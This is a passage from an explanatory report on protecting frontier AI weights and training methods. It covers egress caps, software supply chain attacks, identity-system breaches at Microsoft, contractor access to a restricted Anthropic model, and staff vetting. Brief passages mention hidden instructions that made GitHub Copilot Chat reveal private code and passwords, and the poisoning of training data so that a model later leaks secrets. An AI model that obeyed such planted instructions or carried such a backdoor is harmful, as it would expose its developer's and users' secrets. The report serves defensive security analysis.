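Developers also share some infrastructure with outside companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The providers' technicians can enter the buildings, and in many arrangements the providers' software runs underneath the developer's own. By the clean source principle, these people and programs would have to be as trustworthy as run A requires, but the developer does not hire the people or write the programs.

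Some companies that rent out computing power also compete with the AI developers who use it. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's prospectus saying that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic warned investors about depending on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with computing power while developing rival models. The warning was about losing capacity or paying more for it. Providers have strong commercial reasons to leave customers' data alone, but a spy among their staff would not share those reasons.

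Each extra provider that holds copies of a developer's models adds possible routes to some of the developer's weights. The developer can limit this risk for a single run by keeping its weights at one provider, at the loss of some flexibility. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports, citing Fortune, that Anthropic built its own software layer to distribute work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on any one supplier. Software that can start jobs at every provider is also a shared dependency, and an attacker who controlled it might not need to attack the providers themselves.

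Anthropic is also moving toward data centers where it leases the chips and partners supply the property, power and daily operations. This may remove a cloud company's software as a way to reach the weights, but an attacker could still go through the people who run the building.

Confidential computing might shield the weights from a provider, but current products don't yet protect them well enough for SL5, according to Thiergart and colleagues. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the machine's main processor, so the accelerator cannot enforce it alone. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover, and a provider's staff are well placed to carry them out.

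### How fast the weights can leave

An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network boundary in a given time, could still stop a thief who gets through all these barriers. It works because frontier weights are so large. The shortest time a theft can take is simple to calculate:

time to copy the weights out = size of the weights ÷ cap on outgoing data

Copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about 5.6 hours at a cap of 100 megabytes (MB) per second, and about 23 days at 1 MB per second. The table also shows how much useful text can cross each boundary, assuming four bytes per token and an AI agent that produces 50 tokens a second.

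| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 TB to leave | Tokens per second | Agents working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours | 25 million | 500,000 |
| 10 MB per second | 2.3 days | 2.5 million | 50,000 |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 MB per second | 7.6 months | 25,000 | 500 |
| 0.032 MB per second | 2 years | 8,000 | 160 |

If run A had its own boundary, 1 MB per second might be plenty for evaluators to receive answers and scores and for several thousand agents to work with the model at once. A boundary shared by all twenty projects has to pass everyone's traffic, including data sets, program files, logs and copies of unimportant models. Suppose the other nineteen projects together need 99 MB per second at busy times. The cap must then be at least 100 MB per second, even though run A's own traffic hasn't changed. At that rate a thief could copy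 out run A's weights in 5.6 hours, a hundredth of the time it would take at 1 MB per second.

A thief could take the weights without disturbing the other projects. If their traffic averages 60 MB per second, another 40 MB per second is usually free, which is enough to copy the weights in about 14 hours. The extra traffic would also look less suspicious at this boundary than at one where large transfers are rare.

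The cap matters because it gives defenders time to react. OpenAI's new monitoring system for AI models aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An alarm for human intruders might work at a similar speed. In that hour, an intruder could move 360 gigabytes, or 18 percent of the weights, across a boundary capped at 100 MB per second. At 1 MB per second, the loss would be less than 0.2 percent. But these figures count only what leaves after the activity surfaces. An intruder who stays unnoticed for two years, which RAND considers realistic for state-backed groups, could take all 2 terabytes through a cap of 0.032 MB per second.

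Rounding the weights to fewer digits would speed up the theft further. If a thief accepts a slightly worse model at a quarter of the size, copying it at 1 MB per second would take less than six days instead of 23. A developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file in storage.

A cap on outgoing data also differs from the control that OpenAI described in 2024, which blocked all outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations. Such a list restricts where data can go but doesn't by itself limit how much. The two work well together because a thief then needs both an approved destination and a long time to send the weights.

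Thiergart and colleagues want the SL5 cap built into hardware and placed directly around the enclave that holds the weights. It is meant to hold even if nobody notices the theft and every other safeguard fails. They leave each organization to set the figure based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Under their rules, anything too large to send across the boundary has to travel on encrypted physical media, and each enclave has to fit inside one facility. They concede that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several distant sites. Amazon's Trainium 2 cluster for Anthropic, by contrast, spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi.

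The draft limits the approach to models whose weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the organization needs other controls. A small specialized model may not meet this condition. With a cap of 1 MB per second, 50 gigabytes of weights could be copied out in about 14 hours.

A cap on outbound data can fail to protect the weights behind a successful product because the product's outputs are so large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users. If each received 1,000 tokens a day, the output would total about 4 terabytes, twice the size of the weights in this example. The cap would have to allow that much every day, so it could not make the theft slow. Dividing the service among 100 sites, each with its own cap, would raise the time to 50 days at any one site, but a thief inside all of them could take a different part of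 the weights from each and finish in half a day. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping public services out of the SL5 network.

A developer can reduce the outgoing data in other ways. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, combining results, or sending out only a plan for an experiment that weaker models carry out elsewhere. If four fifths of what run A's model writes is reasoning, removing it would let the developer lower the cap from 1 MB per second to 0.2, and stealing the weights would take 116 days instead of 23. These reductions are easiest while run A's model is still in training and testing, when few people need its outputs. No cap protects the methods behind the model, because an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out.

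## Shared code and research knowledge

The twenty runs also share code and research methods, which creates two separate dangers. If an attacker can change a program that run A uses, run A's machines will carry out the attacker's instructions, which security specialists call a failure of integrity. If an attacker can read how the developer builds its models, the attacker may be able to build something close to run A's model without accessing its weights, which is a failure of confidentiality. A developer protects integrity by limiting who can change shared material, and confidentiality by limiting who can read it.

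### How a change reaches a training job

Suppose an engineer on one of the nineteen ordinary runs maintains a library that loads training data for every run, including run A. The engineer edits the library on a laptop and sends the change to the shared repository, which stores the company's code and a history of every edit. A colleague reviews and approves the change. A build pipeline, a set of programs that turns code into something machines can run, then fetches the library and the packages it depends on, many of which outsiders wrote. The pipeline packs everything into a container and signs it with a cryptographic key. Run A's machines check the signature and start the container. The library then runs inside the training job, which needs run A's weights in memory.

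An attacker who plants a change in the library can therefore reach the weights without an account on run A's team. As a hypothetical example, suppose that fifteen people can access run A's weights, 400 can change code that its job runs, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of a laptop to an attacker. The chance that at least one person loses control of a laptop in a year is about 1.5 percent among the fifteen and about 33 percent among the 400. A short access list gives little protection if many people can change the code.

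Code review reduces this risk because an attacker with one account still needs someone else's approval. It works less well for outside packages, because the reviewer usually sees only the package's name and version number and seldom reads the package itself.

Signing protects against an intruder who swaps the container after the build, because the signature won't match the replacement and the machines won't start it. But the signature only proves that the pipeline produced the container. If malicious code arrived earlier, inside a package, the pipeline signs it too. Signatures from outside publishers have the same weakness. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a software developer's newsletter, they can confirm who released a package but not whether that person was in control of the account.

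### Two attacks through outside packages

Attackers used this route against AI developers twice in the spring of 2026. On March 31 they compromised Axios, a widely used software library. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the attackers were believed to have links to North Korea. The malicious packages were available for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek, but in that time an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one. The workflow signs OpenAI's Mac applications and had access to the certificate used to show that an application comes from the company.

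OpenAI traced the incident to a mistake in the workflow's settings. The workflow identified one of its components by a floating tag, a label that can point to different code over time, instead of by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day wait would have blocked the malicious release, which was only hours old. Such a rule also delays urgent security fixes, unless somebody makes an exception.

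In May, attackers compromised TanStack, another open-source library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories that those employees could open. The repositories contained signing certificates for the company's iOS, Mac and Windows products, so OpenAI had to replace them. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had sped up its rollout of stricter package settings that would have prevented the download, but the phased rollout had not yet reached these two devices.

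The same attack on TanStack reached the French AI company Mistral through one developer's device, and could have spread from Mistral to others. According to Mistral (2026), the attackers published compromised versions of the software kits that its customers use to connect to its models. Each version stayed online for about three hours, and those on one of the two package sites did not work.

Neither company reported losing weights, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or misused the stolen credentials. These are the companies' own accounts, and they concern application signing and customer software, not training jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a case closer to training. In December 2022, attackers replaced a package used by the nightly test version of PyTorch, a standard tool for training models. The substitute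 package extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that software supply chain attacks scored highly for every class of attacker, because so much AI development relies on open-source packages. Tampering with hardware was much harder for the weaker classes. Their study is about theft of knowledge and covers integrity only where it affects secrecy, but many of its measures also protect a training job. At their third level, developers fix the exact version of every outside package, review each package before allowing it, and open unfamiliar code only in a separate environment. At the fourth, independent parties can rebuild critical software from its source code and check that the result is identical, which would reveal anything the build pipeline had added.

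A developer could protect only run A by giving it a frozen copy of the shared code that only its own reviewers can update. Any malicious code added before the freeze would still be in the copy, and the reviewers would have to check every later improvement the team wanted. If teams on the other runs make 200 useful changes a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, that is 50 hours of work, more than one full-time job. A developer could staff this for one important run, but doing it for all twenty would take many more reviewers.

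### What a thief gains from methods alone

Even perfect protection against tampering does not stop someone from reading the code and learning the developer's algorithmic insights. Some of these insights apply before or during training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others apply after the main training, such as using people's preferences to shape a model's answers, or make a finished model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not count raw data or methods that are already public as algorithmic insights.

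Such knowledge can save a thief a great deal of computing power. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a thief with two years' worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power. This is an upper estimate of the saving, because rivals discover many methods independently within two years.

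Someone who steals a training recipe still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of good methods making up for scarce hardware, but DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. It reported $5.6 million in computing costs for its model's final training run, excluding earlier research, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A stolen recipe is therefore most useful to an organization that could nearly have built the model anyway. That organization can also use the recipe for every later model, whereas stolen weights give it only one model, which will become outdated.

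Run A probably uses much of the same recipe as the ordinary runs, so a thief who copies an ordinary run's training code may learn most of what makes run A's model good. An SL4 tier around run A's weights does not prevent this, but it does protect whatever is unique to run A. If the model is dangerous mainly because of its size, the thief still has to pay to train one just as large. If the danger comes from an unusual data set or a clever final stage of training, the developer can try to keep that part within run A's team.

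### RAND's study of insight theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study through RAND in July 2026. They asked 20 experts to assess attackers and defenses before and during a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended in person, and the other ten contributed separately. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature and collected comments on a draft. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could use each method of theft and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers converted these answers to a five-point scale and compared attackers' scores with defenders' to find levels where the proposed protection was too weak or too strong.

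Most of the experts worked in security. Four specialized in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, such as recruiting employees as spies. Only one specialized in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was better equipped to judge how thieves work than how the defenses would affect research. Readers also can't check how closely the experts agreed on particular methods, because the appendix the study cites for the full scores covers another subject.

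The study lists 44 methods of theft in the nine categories that RAND used for weights. It takes 38 of them from RAND and adds six.

| Category | Methods | New for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | None |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | None |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | None |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | None |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights |
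| Human intelligence | 7 | Former employees; drawing secrets out in conversation |
| Access to data or networks, including surveillance | 9 | Surveillance from outside a building; surveillance inside it |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain attacks | 4 | None |

Five of the six additions involve people talking, leaving their jobs, or being seen or heard at work. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious category and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The study cites a 2016 experiment in which testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

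### Why the knowledge will not stay in one place

Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, weights stay on servers and off laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think insights cannot be confined in the same way, at least not completely. Researchers need to know the methods to do their work, so this knowledge also ends up on their laptops and in chat messages, abandoned experiments and drafts of conference papers. Some of the most valuable ideas are so short that an egress limit cannot stop them from leaking. For example, someone could have leaked the attention mechanism behind most current language models in a phone call.

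AI coding assistants can spread the knowledge further. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest lines from a repository that the user isn't allowed to open. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make one such assistant, GitHub Copilot Chat, reveal code and passwords from private repositories. Fortune (2026) reports a similar dilemma at intelligence agencies, where an AI tool needs access to enough secrets to be useful, but giving it access to all of them is too risky. A developer that restricts run A's methods to a few people must therefore also restrict the assistants that everyone else uses.

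### Compartments at each level

Since the knowledge can't stay in one place, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main defense. A compartment is a set of information that only people approved for it may see. The boundaries become stricter at each of the five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They illustrate the boundaries with a researcher on a data team who wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on the choice of data.

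| Level | Boundary between the teams | What the researcher receives | What a thief gets by taking over her account or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | The full recipe, from a repository open to all staff | Insights from every team |
| ISL2 | Informal, with managers sharing only what colleagues need | A summary from the other team's leader | Her team's material and whatever others have shared with her |
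| ISL3 | Named compartments with access lists, confidentiality agreements and monitoring | A summary without the techniques, sent through a logged channel | Her compartment's material and the summary, with a risk of setting off an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys and few or no shared resources | A summary that two people have approved, with a marker unique to her copy | Nothing further about the recipe, even with full control of her team's servers |
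| ISL5 | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers | A summary on removable media, handed over under a two-person rule | Her compartment only, with a new operation needed for each of the others |

ISL2 depends on managers' judgment. The study's overview also places access lists at ISL2, but its detailed benchmarks introduce them at ISL3, where software starts to enforce the boundaries between compartments. Each compartment gets a code word that doesn't hint at its contents, and the identity system checks who may enter. Anyone who controls that system can still add a name to an access list, so ISL3 compartments have the same weakness as the SL4 tier that the criminal group defeated.

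ISL4 addresses this by giving each compartment its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own service for managing them. It also reduces or removes the databases, file systems and other services that sensitive compartments would otherwise share, so that one break-in doesn't expose several of them. The operating system tracks copies of sensitive files and blocks their transfer to unapproved destinations. In the study's example, a thief with full control of the data team's servers learns nothing about the other compartment's recipe. That result assumes separate key management, which the benchmark requires only where feasible. If one team administers all the key services, a thief can attack that team instead.

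At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and anyone who moves between them needs a formal review and possibly a waiting period. The researcher in the example no longer knows who works on the recipe. She sends her question to an administrative office, two people inside the other compartment write a summary, and a security officer checks it. A spy on either team can learn only that team's secrets, and an attacker who wants all of them has to run a separate operation for each compartment.

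### What separation costs researchers

New methods often combine ideas from several teams, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two compartments particularly difficult for AI research. The paperwork is probably the smaller part of the problem. If a developer divides its methods into six compartments and each of the 15 pairs exchanges one question a week, it has 15 questions to answer. If each answer takes half a day from each of two researchers and a security officer, the total is 22.5 working days a week, or the time of about four and a half people, which a large developer could afford.

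The greater loss would be that researchers wouldn't know what to ask about. A researcher who doesn't know that another team has found a better way to filter data can't request a summary of it. She might hear about it at lunch under ISL2, but the ISL5 rules exist to prevent that conversation. This loss is hard to measure because the company never sees the ideas its researchers would have combined. It could also delay safety research, which often requires detailed knowledge of how others trained a model.

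Higher levels also restrict daily work. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers, limits remote work to approved locations, and requires reviews of publications that might involve sensitive work. ISL5 bans remote work on insights and may require staff to live on site.

The experts agreed on the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some with backgrounds in ordinary computer security doubted that it was necessary or worth the money, while most with backgrounds in intelligence considered it essential against states. They disagreed just as much about productivity. Both sides largely accepted that strong security was needed and that it would reduce productivity, but they differed over whether the knowledge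 was valuable enough to justify the disruption, which depends on each company's methods and likely opponents.

### Choosing different levels for weights and insights

A developer can avoid some of that cost by securing weights at SL4 and insights at ISL2, a combination that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable. Securing insights at a higher level than weights makes little sense, because each insight level builds on the weight measures of the same number, and because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

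A lower security level for research insights than for weights is easiest to justify when the likely thief wants to use a dangerous model but couldn't train one. A criminal group could run stolen weights on rented machines, but it would have little use for a training recipe except to sell it. The lower level also makes sense when rivals will probably discover the same methods within months, since strictly limiting access to those methods would delay them only briefly.

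It makes less sense against a state-backed developer that already has the chips and engineers to use the methods. A technique that is applied after training and takes little compute can also be dangerous, because a small team could use it to improve a model whose weights are public. If run A's abilities come from such a technique, ISL2 may be too weak for it even if it is enough for the rest of the recipe. Run A's developer could then put that technique in a stricter compartment, provided its staff realize in time that the technique matters.

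A developer that chooses ISL2 for its insights still has to control code changes strictly. Most researchers could read the shared training code, while only a few people could approve the code that runs beside run A's weights. Researchers could keep combining ideas, and most of the extra work would fall on reviewers and the engineers who run the build pipeline. But the laptops, packages and signing keys that feed the pipeline would need SL4 protection, even if half the company could read the code that passes through it. The nineteen ordinary runs would have to follow the same strict rules as run A, unless the developer built a separate pipeline for run A.

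## Shared staff and identity systems

Even a separate build pipeline for run A would need a list of people who may approve changes. Most companies keep such lists for all their projects in one identity system, which consists of the accounts, sign-on service, permissions and keys that control who may do what. The criminal group in the earlier example got around the SL4 tier by compromising one of that system's administrators, and could have exploited several other parts of the system instead.

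### How one sign-on reaches every run

When a researcher signs in, the sign-on service checks her password and usually a second proof, such as a hardware key. It then issues a token, a short digital statement of who she is, signed with a secret signing key. The weight storage, the code repository and the cluster never receive her password. They check the token's signature and then look up what she is allowed to do.

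Single sign-on is usually safer than a separate login for each application, because the company can require a hardware key everywhere and close a single account when an employee leaves. But every application trusts any token with a valid signature, so someone with a copy of the signing key can pose as anyone in the company without a password or hardware key.

| Shared system | What it does for every project | What an attacker who controls it can do to run A |
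|---|---|---|
| Sign-on service | Issues the tokens that applications accept | Sign in as any member of run A's team |
| Administrator roles | Create accounts and change permissions | Add a name to run A's access list |
| Key management | Holds encryption keys and releases them to approved accounts | Decrypt run A's checkpoints |
| Laptop management | Installs software and settings on staff computers | Run a program on the team's laptops |
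| Account recovery | Gives staff a new password or hardware key when they lose one | Get a working login in a team member's name |

Account recovery is easy to overlook because it looks like office support. Suppose an attacker phones the help desk, claiming to be a researcher on run A who has lost his hardware key. If the help desk can register a new key over the phone, the account is only as secure as the help desk's ability to recognize an impostor. A developer could require the fifteen people on run A's list to replace lost keys in person, which would be a minor inconvenience for them.

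Key management can take some power away from administrators. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights at SL5, and they allow two ways of enforcing this. The first is software that waits for approval from two accounts. An attacker who controls the identity system can create both accounts, as in the earlier calculation, where the approval rule raised run A's protection by only one unit. The second is to split the key so that, for example, any two of five people must combine the parts they hold on their own devices. An identity administrator can create an account for a sixth person, but that account would not come with a part of the key. Splitting the key protects stored weights better than weights in use, because the machines that run the model need the assembled key, and whoever controls those machines does not need the key holders.

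### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a panel of US officials and industry experts, links the group to the Chinese government. The group forged the tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign consumers in to their personal accounts. It opened mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

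Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process led to a large outage. It had no alert for old keys that were still active.

A consumer key should also not have opened government mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it did. In 2018, the company began publishing the keys for consumer and business accounts in one shared list, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Its software libraries checked that a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. The mail system's developers switched to the shared list in 2022 and assumed that the libraries checked both.

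Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft kept it in an isolated production environment, where staff needed background checks, dedicated accounts and special workstations and could not use email or browse the web. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had probably left inside a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which engineers moved to the ordinary corporate network for debugging. In March 2024 it corrected this account, because it had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It still thought that operational errors had most likely let the key leave the isolated environment and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft, which had investigated 46 hypotheses, did not know how or when the theft happened.

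The engineer had joined Microsoft in 2020, when it bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft issued corporate credentials for the device, and the group captured a token and reused it to enter the corporate network between April and August 2021. The group then looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the stolen key, though this is the only other intrusion by the group into its network that the company knows of.

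With the key and the flaw, the group could have opened essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's business email service. It could also have entered other applications that wrongly accepted the key, although Microsoft is confident that the group used only email. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department's security staff had written a rule that raised an alert when a program used mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive license, and few if any of the other victims had that license.

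An AI developer that signs its staff in through an outside company depends on that company's signing keys. Shortening run A's access list would not have blocked an attack with a stolen key, because the forged token carries a name already on the list. OpenAI had this dependency in 2024, when its research environment used Microsoft's business sign-on service. But the key stolen from Microsoft would have opened weight storage only if the storage had the same flaw as the mail system, and nobody has reported that any did. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. One theft at a company whose consumer sign-in system was more than twenty years old is therefore poor evidence of how often signing keys are stolen.

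The case also raises a problem for isolation. Microsoft had already separated its most sensitive keys from its ordinary network. If its leading hypothesis is right, the separation failed when engineers moved files across the boundary for a good reason, routine debugging. Microsoft now forbids moving such files out of the isolated network.

### A test account that led to executives' email

The intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 began somewhere with no secrets worth guarding. The attacker was Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes the path:

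1. From late November 2023, the group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts. It made few attempts on each and routed them through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary sign-ins. One attempt opened an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity.
2. The account belonged to a test tenant, a separate directory of accounts that Microsoft did not use for live services. There the group found an old test application, a program with permissions of its own, which had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
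3. The group created more applications, and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.
5. Through the new applications, it read and copied corporate email.

Microsoft discovered the attack on January 12, about seven weeks after it began. In its first announcement, a week later, Microsoft (2024) wrote that the group had accessed a very small percentage of corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first, the attackers were looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft reported no evidence that they had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

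In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the attackers were using information from the stolen email to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had entered some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group also increased the volume of some parts of its attack, such as password guessing, by as much as tenfold from January to February. Microsoft still had no evidence that customer-facing systems it hosted had been compromised, but it did not repeat its January statement about AI systems.

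A state intelligence service got in with a password an amateur might have guessed, although few amateurs would have hidden their attempts so well or known what to do with the old application. Stricter protection for the executives' mailboxes would probably have made little difference if an application could still obtain a role with access to them. Microsoft wrote that its current rules would require multi-factor authentication if the same test environment were set up today. Such a rule has to cover the whole company, including forgotten accounts.

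This attack is a closer match than the stolen key for a developer with one sensitive run and nineteen ordinary ones, because the attackers started from a low-value project and used a permission that connected it to a high-value one. Training jobs run at night with nobody signed in, so they need program accounts that can read data and write checkpoints. An old program account from a finished run could still have access to storage that run A now uses. The account would not appear on a list of run A's team members, so the developer would have to search the permissions of all its applications to find it.

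But no one has reported that the attackers reached a model's weights, and the case can't show whether weight storage would have been as exposed as email. Many programs, such as calendars and search tools, need access to email, whereas a developer can give far fewer programs access to its weights. Microsoft is also much older than the leading AI developers and has had decades to accumulate forgotten systems. A young company has fewer, though it may create and abandon test environments faster.

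### Access through a contractor

In 2026 outsiders reportedly used a contractor's account to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation, which found that members of a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess at where the model was located online, based on information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

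Anthropic told Bloomberg only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group built simple websites with the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which nobody has confirmed. If the claim is true, the contractor's permissions probably covered a whole class of models, and the new restrictions on Mythos did not change them.

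Mercor also served other AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, and that the hackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. On this account, a flaw in LiteLLM exposed Mercor's files, which helped strangers guess the address of a model at a company the original hackers may never have thought about. A vendor that serves several developers is a shared dependency between companies as well as between training runs.

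The forum members could send the model questions, but no report suggests that they copied its weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut them off. The incident shows that outsiders can gain use of a model restricted to approved partners, and it is some evidence that the weights can stay safe when that happens.

### Vetting follows the person

A developer can change an account's permissions in a minute, but vetting the person who uses it takes much longer. An engineer who moves from an ordinary run to the most sensitive one brings the same debts, foreign contacts and loyalties, and she takes what she learned with her when she moves back. If researchers can move freely between runs, the developer has to vet all of them for the most sensitive run. Otherwise, it has to decide early who may ever work on that run.

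Thiergart and colleagues assign each position at an organization one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and to critical security infrastructure. Obligations build up with the level:

- **SenL-1 and SenL-2:** staff sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring, which consists of periodic criminal record checks and account audits. SenL-1 is for ordinary company access.
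- **SenL-3:** staff also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- **SenL-4:** staff also announce their travel and accept the rule that two people must authorize critical operations. The organization interviews them and their references.
- **SenL-5:** these are the custodians of the weights. They follow special procedures, accept restrictions after they leave the company, and work under intensive monitoring.

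The organization reviews each position every year. It rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive position or monitoring turns up a concern. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee at a random moment, the next scheduled screening is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months away at SenL-5. The employee could copy the weights many times in either period, so the scheme depends more on monitoring and the two-person rule than on repeated screening.

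Because the levels take account of security infrastructure, they should also cover people who never work on run A. Suppose run A has 15 people on its access list. The company also has 10 identity administrators, 6 people who run key management, 9 who manage laptops and 20 on the help desk, and each of them could give themselves or someone else access. By the clean source principle, all 60 people need to be as trustworthy as run A requires, though only a quarter of them work on it. Screening them every 13 months means about 55 screenings a year. The developer could reduce the number of people to 40 by removing the help desk's control over the 15 accounts, but it would still need the identity administrators unless run A had its own identity system.

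#### The limits of private vetting

Under the scheme that Thiergart and colleagues propose, all staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private organizations may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the closest feasible private equivalent to government clearances, but leave open whether it would stop a state's best spies. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. They also require dual authorization, partly because they don't expect private vetting to catch everyone.

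Employment law limits private vetting further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California statute that applies when an employer asks an outside firm for an investigative report on someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy. These rules help applicants correct mistakes, but a specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that they can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies can't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the ways US security agencies may help AI companies. The government could then keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

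A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it had no way to block only the foreign ones. It suspended access to both models worldwide, cut off its own foreign employees, and began to restore access only after the department lifted the controls on June 30.

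Making such a rule permanent would seriously harm research. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a count that Just Security cites. The share who would lose access is smaller, since the count includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but it could still be large. The Just Security article argues for vetting people by what they can reach. Most employees would need only basic checks, those who use unreleased models or run dangerous evaluations would need a review of their foreign contacts and travel, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would need the most rigorous scrutiny. This resembles the SL5 draft's five levels. Under either system, identity administrators would need the most rigorous scrutiny, because they can give themselves the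 ability to move weights.

Even perfect vetting would not stop an attacker who takes over an honest person's laptop. Microsoft found no evidence that a malicious insider took part in the 2023 email intrusion, and it has not accused the engineer from Affirmed Networks of wrongdoing.

### How many people may have access

A developer can also reduce the risk from staff by giving fewer of them access to the weights. RAND's specialists disagreed about whether to cut that number to the low tens, which some considered critical and others considered unnecessary or infeasible.

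A rough calculation supports a short list. It uses the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance as the shared library example, here the chance that a person becomes a thief or loses control of an account to one, and treats these events as independent.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised in a year | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
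| 500 | 39% | 9% |

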